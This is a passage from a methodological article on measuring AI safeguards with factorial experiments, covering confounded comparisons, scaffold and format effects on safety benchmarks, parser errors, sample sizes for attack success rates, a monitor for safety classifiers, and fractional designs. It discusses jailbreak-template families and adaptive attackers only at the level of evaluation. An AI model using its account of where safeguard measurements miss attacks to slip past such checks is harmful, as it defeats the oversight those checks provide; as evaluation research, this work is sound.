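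The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the same model played both buyer and seller. The first version compared no rules with both rules on 30 buyer profiles, and welfare was higher with the rules at every model size. But the guarded and unguarded agents also traded differently. An unguarded seller offered a single package that the buyer had to accept or reject, while a guarded seller offered a base package with optional extras, and the buyer's choice procedure picked the best combination. Buyers who can decline what they don't want will tend to make better deals even if no rule restrains the seller.

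Zhu and Chang then gave every cell the same offer format and choice procedure, and ran all four combinations of the rules on the same profiles. The table shows the change in welfare between using neither rule and using both, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the second version.

| Model size | First version | Same format and choice procedure | Interval | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
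| 1.5B | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 | −2.5 |
| 3B | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 | −0.3 |
| 14B | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 | +35.8 |

The gain at 1.5B shrank by 92 per cent, and the gain at 3B became a loss. The difference between the versions suggests that the format and choice procedure had contributed about 80 units at 1.5B, 49 at 3B and 5 at 14B, although random variation between the runs also affects these figures.

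The first version measured the combined effect of the rules, the optional-extras format and the choice procedure. A marketplace operator could reasonably want that measurement, since adopting the conduct rule would require the format anyway. Zhu and Chang recommend naming such changes as part of the intervention when it is impossible to separate them. In their system they could be separated, because the software processed every offer in the same way before applying the switches for the two rules.

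### An interaction that may be noise

The largest model kept most of its gain. One rule alone lowered welfare by 3.5 units and the other by 8.4, but both together raised it by 23.8. Higher welfare is better, so a positive interaction means that the pair does more than the sum of its parts. The interaction of +35.8 looks like strong evidence that each rule depends on the other. The two losses are simple effects, though Zhu and Chang call them main effects. The main effects are both positive, at about 14.4 and 9.5.

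Zhu and Chang do not interpret the interaction as evidence that the two rules complement each other. It appeared at only one of three model sizes, they noticed it after seeing the results, and each profile had only one conversation per cell. The 30 buyers also completed 23 deals (77 per cent) with no rules and 27 (90 per cent) with both, and those four extra deals account for about 77 per cent of the increase in welfare.

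To see how stable the results were, Zhu and Chang took the four profiles with the largest gains at 14B and ran each one three more times with no rules and three more times with both.

| Profile | Gain in the single run | Average gain in three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +251 | +83.7 |
| B | +191 | −68.3 |
| C | +270 | 0 |
| D | +204 | +135 |
| Average | +229 | +37.6 |

The 95 per cent interval for the new average runs from −34.2 to 109.3. Some fall was inevitable because the largest of 30 noisy results are partly due to luck, so the test cannot estimate the effect of the rules on a typical buyer. It does cast doubt on the original gain at 14B, because that gain depended entirely on these four profiles. Their single-run gains add up to 916 units, while the total for all 30 buyers is about 714, so the other 26 lost nearly 8 units each on average.

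Differences between repeated runs of the same profile in the same cell accounted for 49.9 per cent of the variation in this test, and the presence or absence of the rules for 4.9 per cent. Zhu and Chang had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to a low 0.2, but a single conversation was still not a reliable measurement.

### Scripted sellers as positive controls

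An evaluation may find no effect because the safeguard is useless or because the evaluation can't detect the effect of a useful one. A positive control distinguishes these by including a case where the effect should appear. Zhu and Chang replaced the language-model seller with two simple programs and tested each on 60 profiles. One program always made the most profitable offer. The other forced buyers to take up to two extras that cost more to provide than they were worth to the buyers, unless the conduct rule prevented it.

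| Scripted seller | Change for buyers | Change for sellers | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The rules raised welfare against the wasteful seller, so the scoring can detect a benefit when there is one. They lowered welfare against the profit-maximising seller, which already chose the best possible package for each buyer and kept all the gains. Buyers gained the same amount in both cases, because the two seller programs made the same offers once both rules applied. An evaluator who measured only the benefit to buyers would have thought the rules equally successful against both sellers.

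Whether the rules help therefore depends on how the seller behaves, and it is unclear which program the language models resemble. Zhu and Chang tried three prompts on the 14B seller, with three profiles and two runs each. A seller told to comply with the platform made an average profit of 25.8, an ordinary self-interested seller made 57.5, and a seller under explicit pressure to make money made 33.8. The test is too small to show that pressure backfires, but it gives no good evidence that the prompts produce the intended behaviour. An evaluation of safeguards has the same problem when a simulated attacker does not really attack. An agent scripted to attempt the prohibited action every time would serve as a positive control for a module meant to block that action.

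Zhu and Chang classify their first result as invalid and the controlled one as inconclusive, and decline to conclude that the rules don't work. Both list the company Blossom AI as their affiliation, but the audit weakened their own favourable finding. The audit's scope is narrow because all the language-model agents came from one family, and 43 of the 60 synthetic buyers had alternatives with negative value, which made almost any deal worth accepting.

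### When a scaffold changes the question

An unintended difference between conditions can also arise inside the system, where the evaluator does not see it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied scaffolds, the code that surrounds a model and organises its calls. The study crossed six models with four safety benchmarks and four configurations, for 60,112 scored responses. In the direct configuration, the model answered each question in a single call. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. The fourth configuration, map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent each part to a separate "worker" call, and combined the results.

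The average share of safe answers was 75.9 per cent in the direct configuration, 75.1 with tools and 75.0 with a critic. With map-reduce it was 68.6, which is 7.3 points below direct (95 per cent interval 6.4 to 8.1). Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and splitting up a question usually removed the answer options, so the loss cannot be attributed to delegation alone. Gringras traced 150 questions through map-reduce and found markers of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than 5 of the inputs at any worker position. Most workers were therefore answering an open-ended question, and the options reappeared only in the final call.

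Gringras then ran a separate 2×2 experiment that crossed answer format with scaffolding. Five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, either directly or through three workers that each saw the whole question. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70.2 | 76.6 | +6.5 |
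| Three workers with the full question | 70.2 | 76.1 | +5.9 |

The format changed the score by about 6 points on average, while the workers made almost no difference in either format. The effect of format varied in direction between tests. Open-ended questions raised the score by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and by 4.8 on a test of social bias, but lowered it by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. The comparison is also confounded, because code scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. It doesn't directly explain the loss under map-reduce either, because these workers never lost the options.

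A more direct test put the options back into every worker's prompt. On 200 questions from two benchmarks, this recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, 63 per cent for Mistral Large 2, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Under map-reduce, the five models together had given 173 fewer safe answers, and restoring the options regained 103, or about 60 per cent. So on these questions, most, but not all, of the apparent scaffold effect was a format effect. The 60 per cent is approximate because the restored options came with an instruction to consider them and the test was a separate run.

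The earlier post went further and said that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". It also reported that the choice of scaffold explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 19.3 per cent. The paper's October 2026 version revises these shares to 0.5 and 15.1 per cent, and says that its comparisons cannot show how much of the loss is due to format and how much to reasoning.

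Scaffolds can still be harmful despite their small share. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, and such opposite effects nearly cancel in an average. The benchmark's share also depends on which benchmarks were chosen, because they differ in difficulty and in how they define safety. Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points.

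### The same scoring code, different errors

Every cell needs the same parser, but a shared parser can still distort some cells more than others. The last row of the error table applies only if a parser flaw shifts all four cells by the same amount. If the safeguards change how the model writes, a flaw that affects only certain kinds of reply will shift the cells by different amounts.

Gringras found an example while comparing two frameworks for building agents, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Their scores differed by 48 points on a test of facts about AI. When the scoring code could not find a clearly marked answer, it accepted any standalone capital letter, so it counted the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as an answer. CrewAI's replies were typically a single letter, but those from the OpenAI framework averaged 765 characters and often triggered the error. Restricting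 the code to valid answer letters cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug by reading raw replies next to their scores, after an analysis of alternative statistical choices had not revealed it.

A safety prompt that leads a model to explain itself at length could produce the same kind of error, and so could a scorer that recognises refusals by keywords. Gringras compared keyword scoring with a language-model judge on five exploratory findings and concluded that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, a fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 when the judge scored the replies.

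The rate of unreadable replies can also differ between conditions. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the parser failed on 0.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's direct answers but on 5.7 per cent of its map-reduce answers. Counting these failures as unsafe gives a loss of 14.7 points under map-reduce, while excluding them gives a loss of 10.7. Both figures are valid, because unreadable output is a failure in practice but does not show that the model chose an unsafe answer. Evaluators should report the failure rate for each cell and calculate the effects both ways.

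### Making the interface a factor

Holding the interface constant tests a safeguard in only that interface, so a developer who expects to use it in several can vary the interface deliberately. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of scenarios in which an agent is about to take an action, such as sending a file. The two scenarios in a pair differ only in one fact that determines whether the action is safe, for instance whether a transfer rule covers the recipient. Sensitivity is how much more often the agent takes the action when it is safe than when it is unsafe, so a higher figure is better.

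Chen and colleagues tested six models under every combination of two interface features, framing and choice. They framed the decision either as a checkpoint, telling the model that it was only recording a decision, or as a natural continuation of the task. They offered either a binary choice (take the action or stop) or an open one, with other actions also available. The table shows sensitivity in percentage points. The interaction is the effect of restricting the choice to binary under checkpoint framing minus the same effect under natural framing.

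| Model | Checkpoint, binary | Checkpoint, open | Natural, binary | Natural, open | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +12.1 |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | +28.0 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | +18.9 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +13.4 |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | +16.1 |

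Averaged over the two kinds of choice, checkpoint framing raised sensitivity in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Restricting the choice had a less consistent effect. Under natural framing, the restriction raised DeepSeek's sensitivity by 32.4 points and lowered Mistral's by 18.3. The models chose one of the additional options in only 111 of 43,200 responses, so offering alternatives can change how a model treats the original action even when it rarely chooses them.

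A mismatched comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose an evaluator tests GLM without a safeguard in the natural, open interface, and then with a safeguard at a binary checkpoint. Sensitivity would rise from 3.1 to 36.1 even if the safeguard did nothing. No single correction could remove the error for every model, because the change of interface adds 33.0 points for GLM, 31.4 for DeepSeek and only 6.6 for Mistral.

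The framing factor changes several things at once. The checkpoint prompts include statements that the response is only a decision, that no tool will run and that there will be no further turn. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the protocol as a whole rather than to any one phrase. The scenarios are also imperfect. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, and both approved every aspect of 105.

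An evaluator can apply the same approach to a safeguard by testing each interface with it off and on. If the safeguard has a similar effect in every interface tested, the developer has some reason to expect that effect in an untested one. If not, the evaluator needs to report the results for each interface separately.

### Checks before reading any effect

The most basic check is to save the full configuration of every run and compare the files automatically. Apart from the safeguard switches, they should be identical in model version, provider, sampling settings, token limit, number of turns and retries, parser and judge. Each file should record what the provider ran as well as what the evaluator requested. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The choice of provider can also matter. Parsing failed on 3.0 per cent of Gemini's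 multiple-choice replies through one provider and on 0.6 per cent through each of two others.

The same setting can affect some cells more than others. A token limit, for example, may cut off more replies in cells where replies are longer, so the evaluator should count truncated and empty replies in each cell. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the output limit.

Run order matters because providers update models, and services slow down or fail at busy times. If the evaluator finishes one cell before starting the next, any change during the experiment looks like an effect of a safeguard. To avoid this, the evaluator can interleave the cells, running each test case in all four, in random order, before moving on to the next. A change midway then affects every cell about equally.

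Replies sent to a language-model judge should contain no sign of which cell they came from. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold and the model's identity before scoring. Safeguards make this harder, because a module's standard block message shows that the module was on. Code can record the blocks instead, so that the judge scores only replies the tested model wrote. The judge can also change over time, so the evaluator should score all the cells together and later re-score a sample. When Gringras re-scored 10,870 responses, 98.3 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

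Finally, the evaluator can run the unprotected cell twice under two labels and process each copy as a separate condition. The two attack success rates should be nearly equal, and any gap shows how large a difference the procedure can produce without a safeguard. In the worked example, the prompt lowered that rate by 5 points when the module was already on. If the two baselines differed by 6 points, the evaluator would have no grounds for attributing those 5 points to the prompt.

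## How many runs are needed, and what small samples cannot show

Even when the four cells differ only in their safeguards, their rates come from a limited number of attacks, and a different set of attacks would have given somewhat different rates. Rates of 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent could come from 20 attacks per cell or 20,000, so the evaluator needs to know how precise each effect estimate is. Estimates of interactions are the least precise.

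### Standard errors for four cells

Suppose the evaluator tests each cell on *n* attacks and uses different attacks in each cell, so that all the results are independent. An attack success rate *p* then has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When an analyst adds or subtracts independent rates, their variances add up. The interaction is *ab* − *a* − *b* + (1), so

variance of the interaction = *S*/*n*,

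where *S* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells. A main effect combines the same four rates with different signs and then halves the result. Halving an estimate divides its variance by four, which gives *S*/4*n*. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect.

In the worked example, *S* is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.5375. With 200 attacks per cell, or 800 runs in total, the estimates in percentage points are as follows.

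| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's main effect | −12.5 | 2.6 | −17.6 to −7.4 |
| Prompt's effect, module off | −20 | 4.5 | −28.8 to −11.2 |
| Prompt's effect, module on | −5 | 2.6 | −10.1 to +0.1 |
| Interaction | +15 | 5.2 | +4.8 to +25.2 |

The main effect is −12.5 ± 5.1 points and the interaction is +15 ± 10.2 points. The safeguards almost certainly overlap on the difference scale, but the overlap could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points.

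The module changes the prompt's effect, but only the interaction's own interval supports that conclusion. In the two middle rows, the prompt's effect is statistically significant without the module and not significant with it. Inferring an interaction from that contrast is a common mistake, since two effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold while differing by very little.

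On the ratio scale the example has no interaction, but that estimate is uncertain too. The variance of the logarithm of a success rate *p* measured over *n* attacks is roughly (1 − *p*)/(*np*). Summing over the four cells gives a variance of (1.5 + 4 + 9 + 19)/200 = 0.1675, and so a standard error of 0.41. On the original scale, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.45 to 2.2 times the independence prediction, so they cannot establish that the layers fail independently. More than half of the variance comes from the cell with both safeguards, where only 10 of the 200 attacks succeeded. Narrowing the range to between 0.8 and 1.25 would take about 2,600 attacks per cell.

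### Four times the sample, or sixteen

Evaluators usually plan for 80 per cent power, which means that an effect of the stated size would come out statistically significant in 80 per cent of repetitions. The true effect must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an interaction of size δ, this requires

*n* = 7.85 × *S*/δ² per cell,

and a main effect of the same size requires a quarter as many. The table uses the value of *S* from the worked example.

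| Size of the effect, points | Attacks per cell for a main effect | Attacks per cell for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 106 |
| 10 | 106 | 422 |
| 5 | 422 | 1,688 |

Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times. For example, a 10-point main effect requires 106 attacks per cell, while a 5-point interaction requires 1,688. The statistician Andrew Gelman stated this rule in 2018 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and explained it again in a 2023 post of the same name.

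Gelman also calculated that a study with 80 per cent power for the main effect has about 10 per cent power for an interaction half as large. The few interactions that reach significance are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true size. In a safeguard evaluation with 80 per cent power for a 10-point main effect, the estimated interaction must exceed 14 points to be significant. The significant estimates average about 17 points if the true interaction is 5. If only those estimates are published, a developer who reads them would think the safeguards overlap heavily.

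The factor of sixteen assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman had in mind treatments in psychology and medicine whose effects vary moderately between groups of people. Strong safeguards often overlap enough to produce a much larger interaction. When either of two safeguards is enough on its own, the interaction is twice as large as each main effect, so estimating the interaction takes the same sample size as estimating a main effect. Small evaluations can therefore detect near-total redundancy or near-total dependence, but they are poor at measuring partial overlap, which is probably more common.

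### The same attacks in every cell

These calculations assume different attacks in each cell, which evaluators should avoid when they can. If an evaluator runs the same attacks in all four cells and scores success as 1 and failure as 0, they can calculate the interaction for each attack separately. The standard error then depends on how much the interaction varies between attacks.

Suppose that each of the 200 attacks gives the same result every time, and that the two safeguards together stop exactly the attacks that at least one of them stops alone. The interaction is then 1 for the 15 per cent of attacks that either safeguard would stop without the other, and 0 for the rest. The interval for the average interaction shrinks from ±10.2 points to ±4.9, and the interval for the main effect shrinks from ±5.1 to ±3.7. The interaction's standard error is now only 1.3 times the main effect's. The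 range on the ratio scale also narrows, to between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the independence prediction, but it is still compatible with substantially correlated failures.

The gain from pairing depends on how consistently the same attacks are hard across cells. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing two systems reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n*, where *x* is a system's average score on a given test case and Cov is the covariance. This reduction needs no extra runs. Miller's numerical example understates it, giving a third for two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.5, when the formula gives a half. The 969 questions he recommends for detecting a 3-point difference should therefore be about 727.

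### Attacks that resemble each other

Attack sets often contain families of similar prompts, such as one jailbreak template filled in with ten different requests. If a safeguard detects the template, it may stop all ten, so the ten results carry little more information than one. The evaluator therefore needs to cluster standard errors by family, because clustering by test case treats the ten prompts as independent.

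Miller measured how clustering changes the standard error on three published tests, using Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 1.34 points with clustering by passage and 0.44 without, a ratio of about 3. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, and 1.10 for another reading test with about three questions per passage.

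For families of equal size *m*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. If the 200 attacks in each cell came from 20 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7. The 200 attacks would give only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the interval around the interaction of +15 would widen from ±10.2 to about ±20. The evaluator could no longer tell whether the safeguards overlap. Adding more versions of the same 20 templates would barely help.

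### Dividing a budget between cases and replicates

Replicates reduce only one of two sources of error. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of cases and a part that comes from random variation in the model's output. The same split applies to the interaction. With *n* attacks and *K* replicates of each attack in every cell,

variance of the interaction = (*C* + *G*/*K*)/*n*.

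Here *C* measures how much the true interaction differs between attacks, and *G* is the variance from generation, summed over the four cells. More replicates shrink *G*/*K* but do not change *C*, while more attacks shrink both.

Suppose *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.3, and the budget allows 2,000 runs, or 500 per cell.

| Attacks | Replicates of each | 95% interval for the interaction, points |
|---|---|---|
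| 500 | 1 | ±5.5 |
| 250 | 2 | ±6.2 |
| 100 | 5 | ±7.8 |
| 50 | 10 | ±10.0 |

If creating new attacks takes no resources, it is best to run each one once. The total number of runs fixes the generation part, *G*/*nK*, so repeating attacks within that total only reduces the number of different attacks. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar result for tests of language models that grade other models' work.

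Writing new attacks sometimes takes effort, though. With only 100 attacks, an evaluator can narrow the interval from ±12.4 points with single runs to ±7.8 with five replicates and ±7.1 with ten, but no number of replicates would bring it below ±6.2. If writing a new attack takes as many resources as *c* runs, the best number of replicates is √(*cG*/4*C*), which is about five when *c* is 40.

Published measurements seem to disagree about whether the choice of questions or the randomness of generation contributes more noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and attributed about 80 per cent of the variance to differences between questions. Its procedure therefore added new questions until none remained, then new wordings of the prompt. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring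 all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that generation usually contributed more noise.

The two results are compatible because the first concerns single scores and the second concerns paired differences. Pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty but none of the randomness in generation, so that randomness makes up most of the remaining variation. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of the problems, the difference between their scores must reach the following size to be statistically significant.

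| | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

A factorial ablation compares a model with itself under different safeguards, so attack difficulty may be even more strongly correlated across its cells than between two different models. Replicates are likely to be worthwhile once the evaluator has run out of good attacks, especially when outputs vary as much as they did in the hotel marketplace, where repeated conversations with the same buyer differed far more than the rules could explain. A pilot with several replicates per attack gives estimates of *C* and *G*. It is much less useful for estimating the size of an effect, because small samples make that estimate too imprecise to plan around. The evaluator should instead plan to detect the smallest effect that would change the developer's decision.

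Repeated runs can also show where more runs would be wasted. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between repeated runs to bound the error, which gives narrower intervals when the runs mostly agree. On a programming test with a budget of 1,100 outputs per model configuration, these intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6 per cent.

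Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature as an alternative to replicates, unless the product will run at the lower temperature. In his example of a true-or-false test, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in generation but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which replicates cannot reduce.

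This analysis treats the attacks as a sample from a larger population. A developer who cares only about one fixed list of attacks can drop *C* from the formula, but Wang notes that few evaluators are in that position. A list of 100 attacks is useful mainly as evidence of how the system handles attacks that are not on it.

### An interaction that shrank with more replicates

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how an interaction can change as replicates accumulate. The study tested a monitor that tracks a safety classifier's scores and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. The experiment crossed four classifiers, five kinds of change in the incoming text (such as paraphrased harmful requests or requests with machine-generated suffixes), and two settings for how many recent scores the monitor examined. It ran each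 combination with several random seeds and measured the delay, in prompts, between the change and the alarm.

With 5 seeds, the interaction between classifier and kind of change accounted for 25.8 per cent of the variance in delay, the largest share. With 20 seeds, it accounted for 18.6 per cent, less than the classifier (24.8) or the kind of change (23.9). Leong withdrew the claim that the interaction dominates but maintained that it is substantial.

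The averages show the interaction. With the DeBERTa classifier, the monitor took 28.4 prompts to detect paraphrases and 36.5 to detect suffixes. With Llama Guard, it took 69.6 and 27.9. A developer who tuned the monitor on one classifier could badly misjudge how many prompts it needs with the other.

The size of the interaction is much less certain than the fall from 25.8 to 18.6 suggests. Of the 800 runs, Leong excluded 106 in which the alarm sounded before the change or in a matching stream with no change. These exclusions were most common in two of the suffix conditions, so they were not random. When Leong filled in the missing delays in a sensitivity analysis, the interaction's share fell to between 2 and 3 per cent. Quadrupling the number of seeds had made the estimate more precise but did not fix this problem. An evaluation of safeguards would have the same problem if, for example,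 it discarded unreadable replies and most of them came from one cell.

### When no attack succeeds

Small samples cause particular trouble when failures are rare, as they should be in the cell with both safeguards. The usual 95 per cent interval for a rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If no attack succeeds, the formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which would mean that the safeguards certainly never fail.

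Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use such formulas with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, also fell short. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 per cent and keeps a sensible width when the observed rate is zero. They deliberately give no exact threshold. For safeguards, the number of successful attacks is a better guide to whether the sample is large enough than the number of attempts. In the worked example, the cell with both safeguards has 200 attempts but only 10 successes.

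If none of 250 independent attacks succeeds, the evaluator can rule out success rates above about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A true rate of *p* would produce no successes with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 1.19 per cent. A two-sided 95 per cent interval would reach about 1.5 per cent. For *n* attacks with no successes, the one-sided bound is roughly 3/*n*. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, a system facing 10,000 similar attacks a month could still suffer 120 successful ones. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes.

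This bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same population as the test set. An adaptive attacker searches for weaknesses, and may need only one that the test set never sampled. Even an unskilled attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of success, has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator also cannot apply 3/*n* to the thousands of attempts in an adaptive campaign like the one that Deep and colleagues ran, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. Such a campaign shows how long one attacker failed against the system, and a different attacker might do better.

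Logistic regression also cannot give a finite estimate of the interaction when no attacks succeed in one cell. Suppose that 100, 50, 25 and 0 of 250 attacks succeed in the four cells. The odds in the last cell are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the fit keeps improving as the coefficient on the product term decreases without limit. Depending on the software, the analyst gets a warning or an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error. The resulting *p*-value is close to 1, which could be mistaken for evidence of no interaction. On the difference scale the estimate is finite, at +10 points, but its usual standard error treats the last cell's success rate as known to be exactly zero.

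Analysts have three main ways around this. Exact tests count the possible outcomes instead of relying on an approximation. For two cells with 250 attacks each, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.06 for five successes against none and *p* = 0.03 for six against none. An exact paired test gives nearly the same values if all the differences are in the same direction. These tests suit comparisons between two cells better than interactions, and Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test overly conservative in small samples.

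Penalised regression discourages extreme coefficients. In a 2×2 design without separate baselines for each attack, Firth's method, the common version, amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to every cell. In the example, this gives a product coefficient of about −3.1, while adding a whole success and a whole failure gives −2.4. The data rule out only coefficients of small magnitude, so the size of the estimate depends largely on the correction.

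Bayesian models make that dependence explicit by stating a prior. In the simplest version that Bowyer and colleagues describe, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible beforehand. The analyst draws thousands of plausible rates for each cell, calculates the interaction for each set of draws, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent. The same draws can be used to calculate the interaction on any scale. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only Bayesian models that accounted for the structure of the data gave reliable intervals for clustered questions in small samples. Their paired model covers two systems, so an analyst would need to extend it to four cells. The uniform prior gives high failure rates as much weight as low ones, so an evaluator testing very strong safeguards should check whether a different prior changes the answer.

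### A missing interaction is not evidence of additivity

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example had found an interaction of +8 ± 10.2 points. The interval runs from −2.2 to +18.2, so the safeguards could be nearly additive or could overlap by 18 points. The result is not statistically significant, and papers often describe such effects as additive, but if the true interaction were 8 points, an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three.

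An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the evaluator chooses a margin within which an interaction would be too small to matter, for example ±5 points. The evaluator can then claim approximate additivity only if the 90 per cent interval for the interaction lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level.)

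With 200 independent attacks per cell and the variances of the worked example, the 90 per cent interval is ±8.5 points, so even an estimated interaction of exactly zero could not have passed. Passing becomes possible only at about 580 attacks per cell, and an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true interaction is zero requires about 1,850. Pairing or a wider margin would lower these numbers, but the right margin depends on the decision. If the developer needs the prompt to remove at least 3 points with the module on, testing that simple effect directly is simpler than trying to establish additivity.

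An evaluator who chooses the margin or scale after seeing the results can almost always find one that gives the preferred answer. Gelman describes interactions as an escape valve in weak research, because they let researchers claim a finding when they don't find the main effect they hoped for. Preregistration limits this freedom by having the evaluator record the main comparison, scale, margin, sample size, clustering and treatment of invalid runs before collecting any data, and label anything else exploratory. Walwyn and colleagues endorse similar guidance for clinical trials, which includes reporting the interaction and its precision for each main comparison, whether or not the interaction is significant.

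Preregistering a study does not guarantee the resources to complete it. Leong planned 3,600 runs for the factorial experiment but carried out 800, and chose which eight comparisons to highlight only after seeing the results. In a later set of experiments, one arm used 20 prompts per setting instead of 100, and another used 6 per cent of its planned budget. Leong classifies this later set as exploratory. Because the plans were public, readers can see where the study fell short of them.

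## Designs for three or more safeguards

Many systems have more than two safeguards. Each additional safeguard doubles the number of cells in a full factorial design, because every existing combination has to be run with and without it. The table assumes 200 test cases with three replicates each, or 600 runs per cell.

| Safeguards | Cells | Runs | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Higher-order interactions |
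|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,400 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,800 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 9,600 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 19,200 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 38,400 | 6 | 15 | 42 |

With three or more safeguards, a two-way interaction is an average over all settings of the other safeguards. A three-way interaction is the change in a two-way interaction when a third safeguard is switched on, and higher-order interactions are defined in the same way.

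### The same runs spread over more cells

An evaluator limited to 2,400 runs can still test five safeguards by putting 75 runs in each of the 32 cells. This design estimates main effects almost as precisely as a four-cell design would, because each estimate still compares 1,200 runs with the safeguard to 1,200 without it. Walwyn and colleagues show mathematically that, with the same total sample, a 2×2×2 design estimates main effects and two-way interactions as precisely as a 2×2 design.

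Simple effects lose precision as safeguards are added, because each compares only two cells. With five safeguards, a simple effect's standard error is four times that of a main effect, compared with 1.4 times in a 2×2 design.

The number of interactions also grows with the number of safeguards. Five safeguards have ten possible two-way interactions. Even if none exist, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

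If the total number of runs is fixed, adding safeguards can also reduce the variety of attacks. If every attack runs once in every cell, 2,400 runs cover 600 attacks in a 2×2 design but only 75 in a 32-cell design. The evaluator can avoid this by running each attack in a balanced subset of the cells.

A fractional factorial design runs every attack on only a chosen subset of the cells. The statistician David Finney introduced such designs in 1945, extending Fisher's work. They reduce the number of systems to set up, but not the total number of runs needed for a given precision. Eight cells with 600 runs each estimate a main effect about as precisely as 16 cells with 300 runs each, and the 16 cells leave no effects aliased. A fraction is worthwhile mainly when each cell needs substantial resources, such as its own training run or a team of human attackers. For safeguards that a developer can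 turn on and off in a settings file, a full design with fewer runs per cell is usually better.

### Four safeguards in eight cells

Suppose the safeguards are a system prompt (A), an input filter (B), an output filter (C) and human confirmation of the agent's actions (D). A full design has 16 cells. The evaluator can choose eight of them as follows.

1. Write −1 for off and +1 for on.
2. List the eight combinations of A, B and C.
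3. In each combination, multiply the three signs and set D to the product. This rule is written D = ABC.

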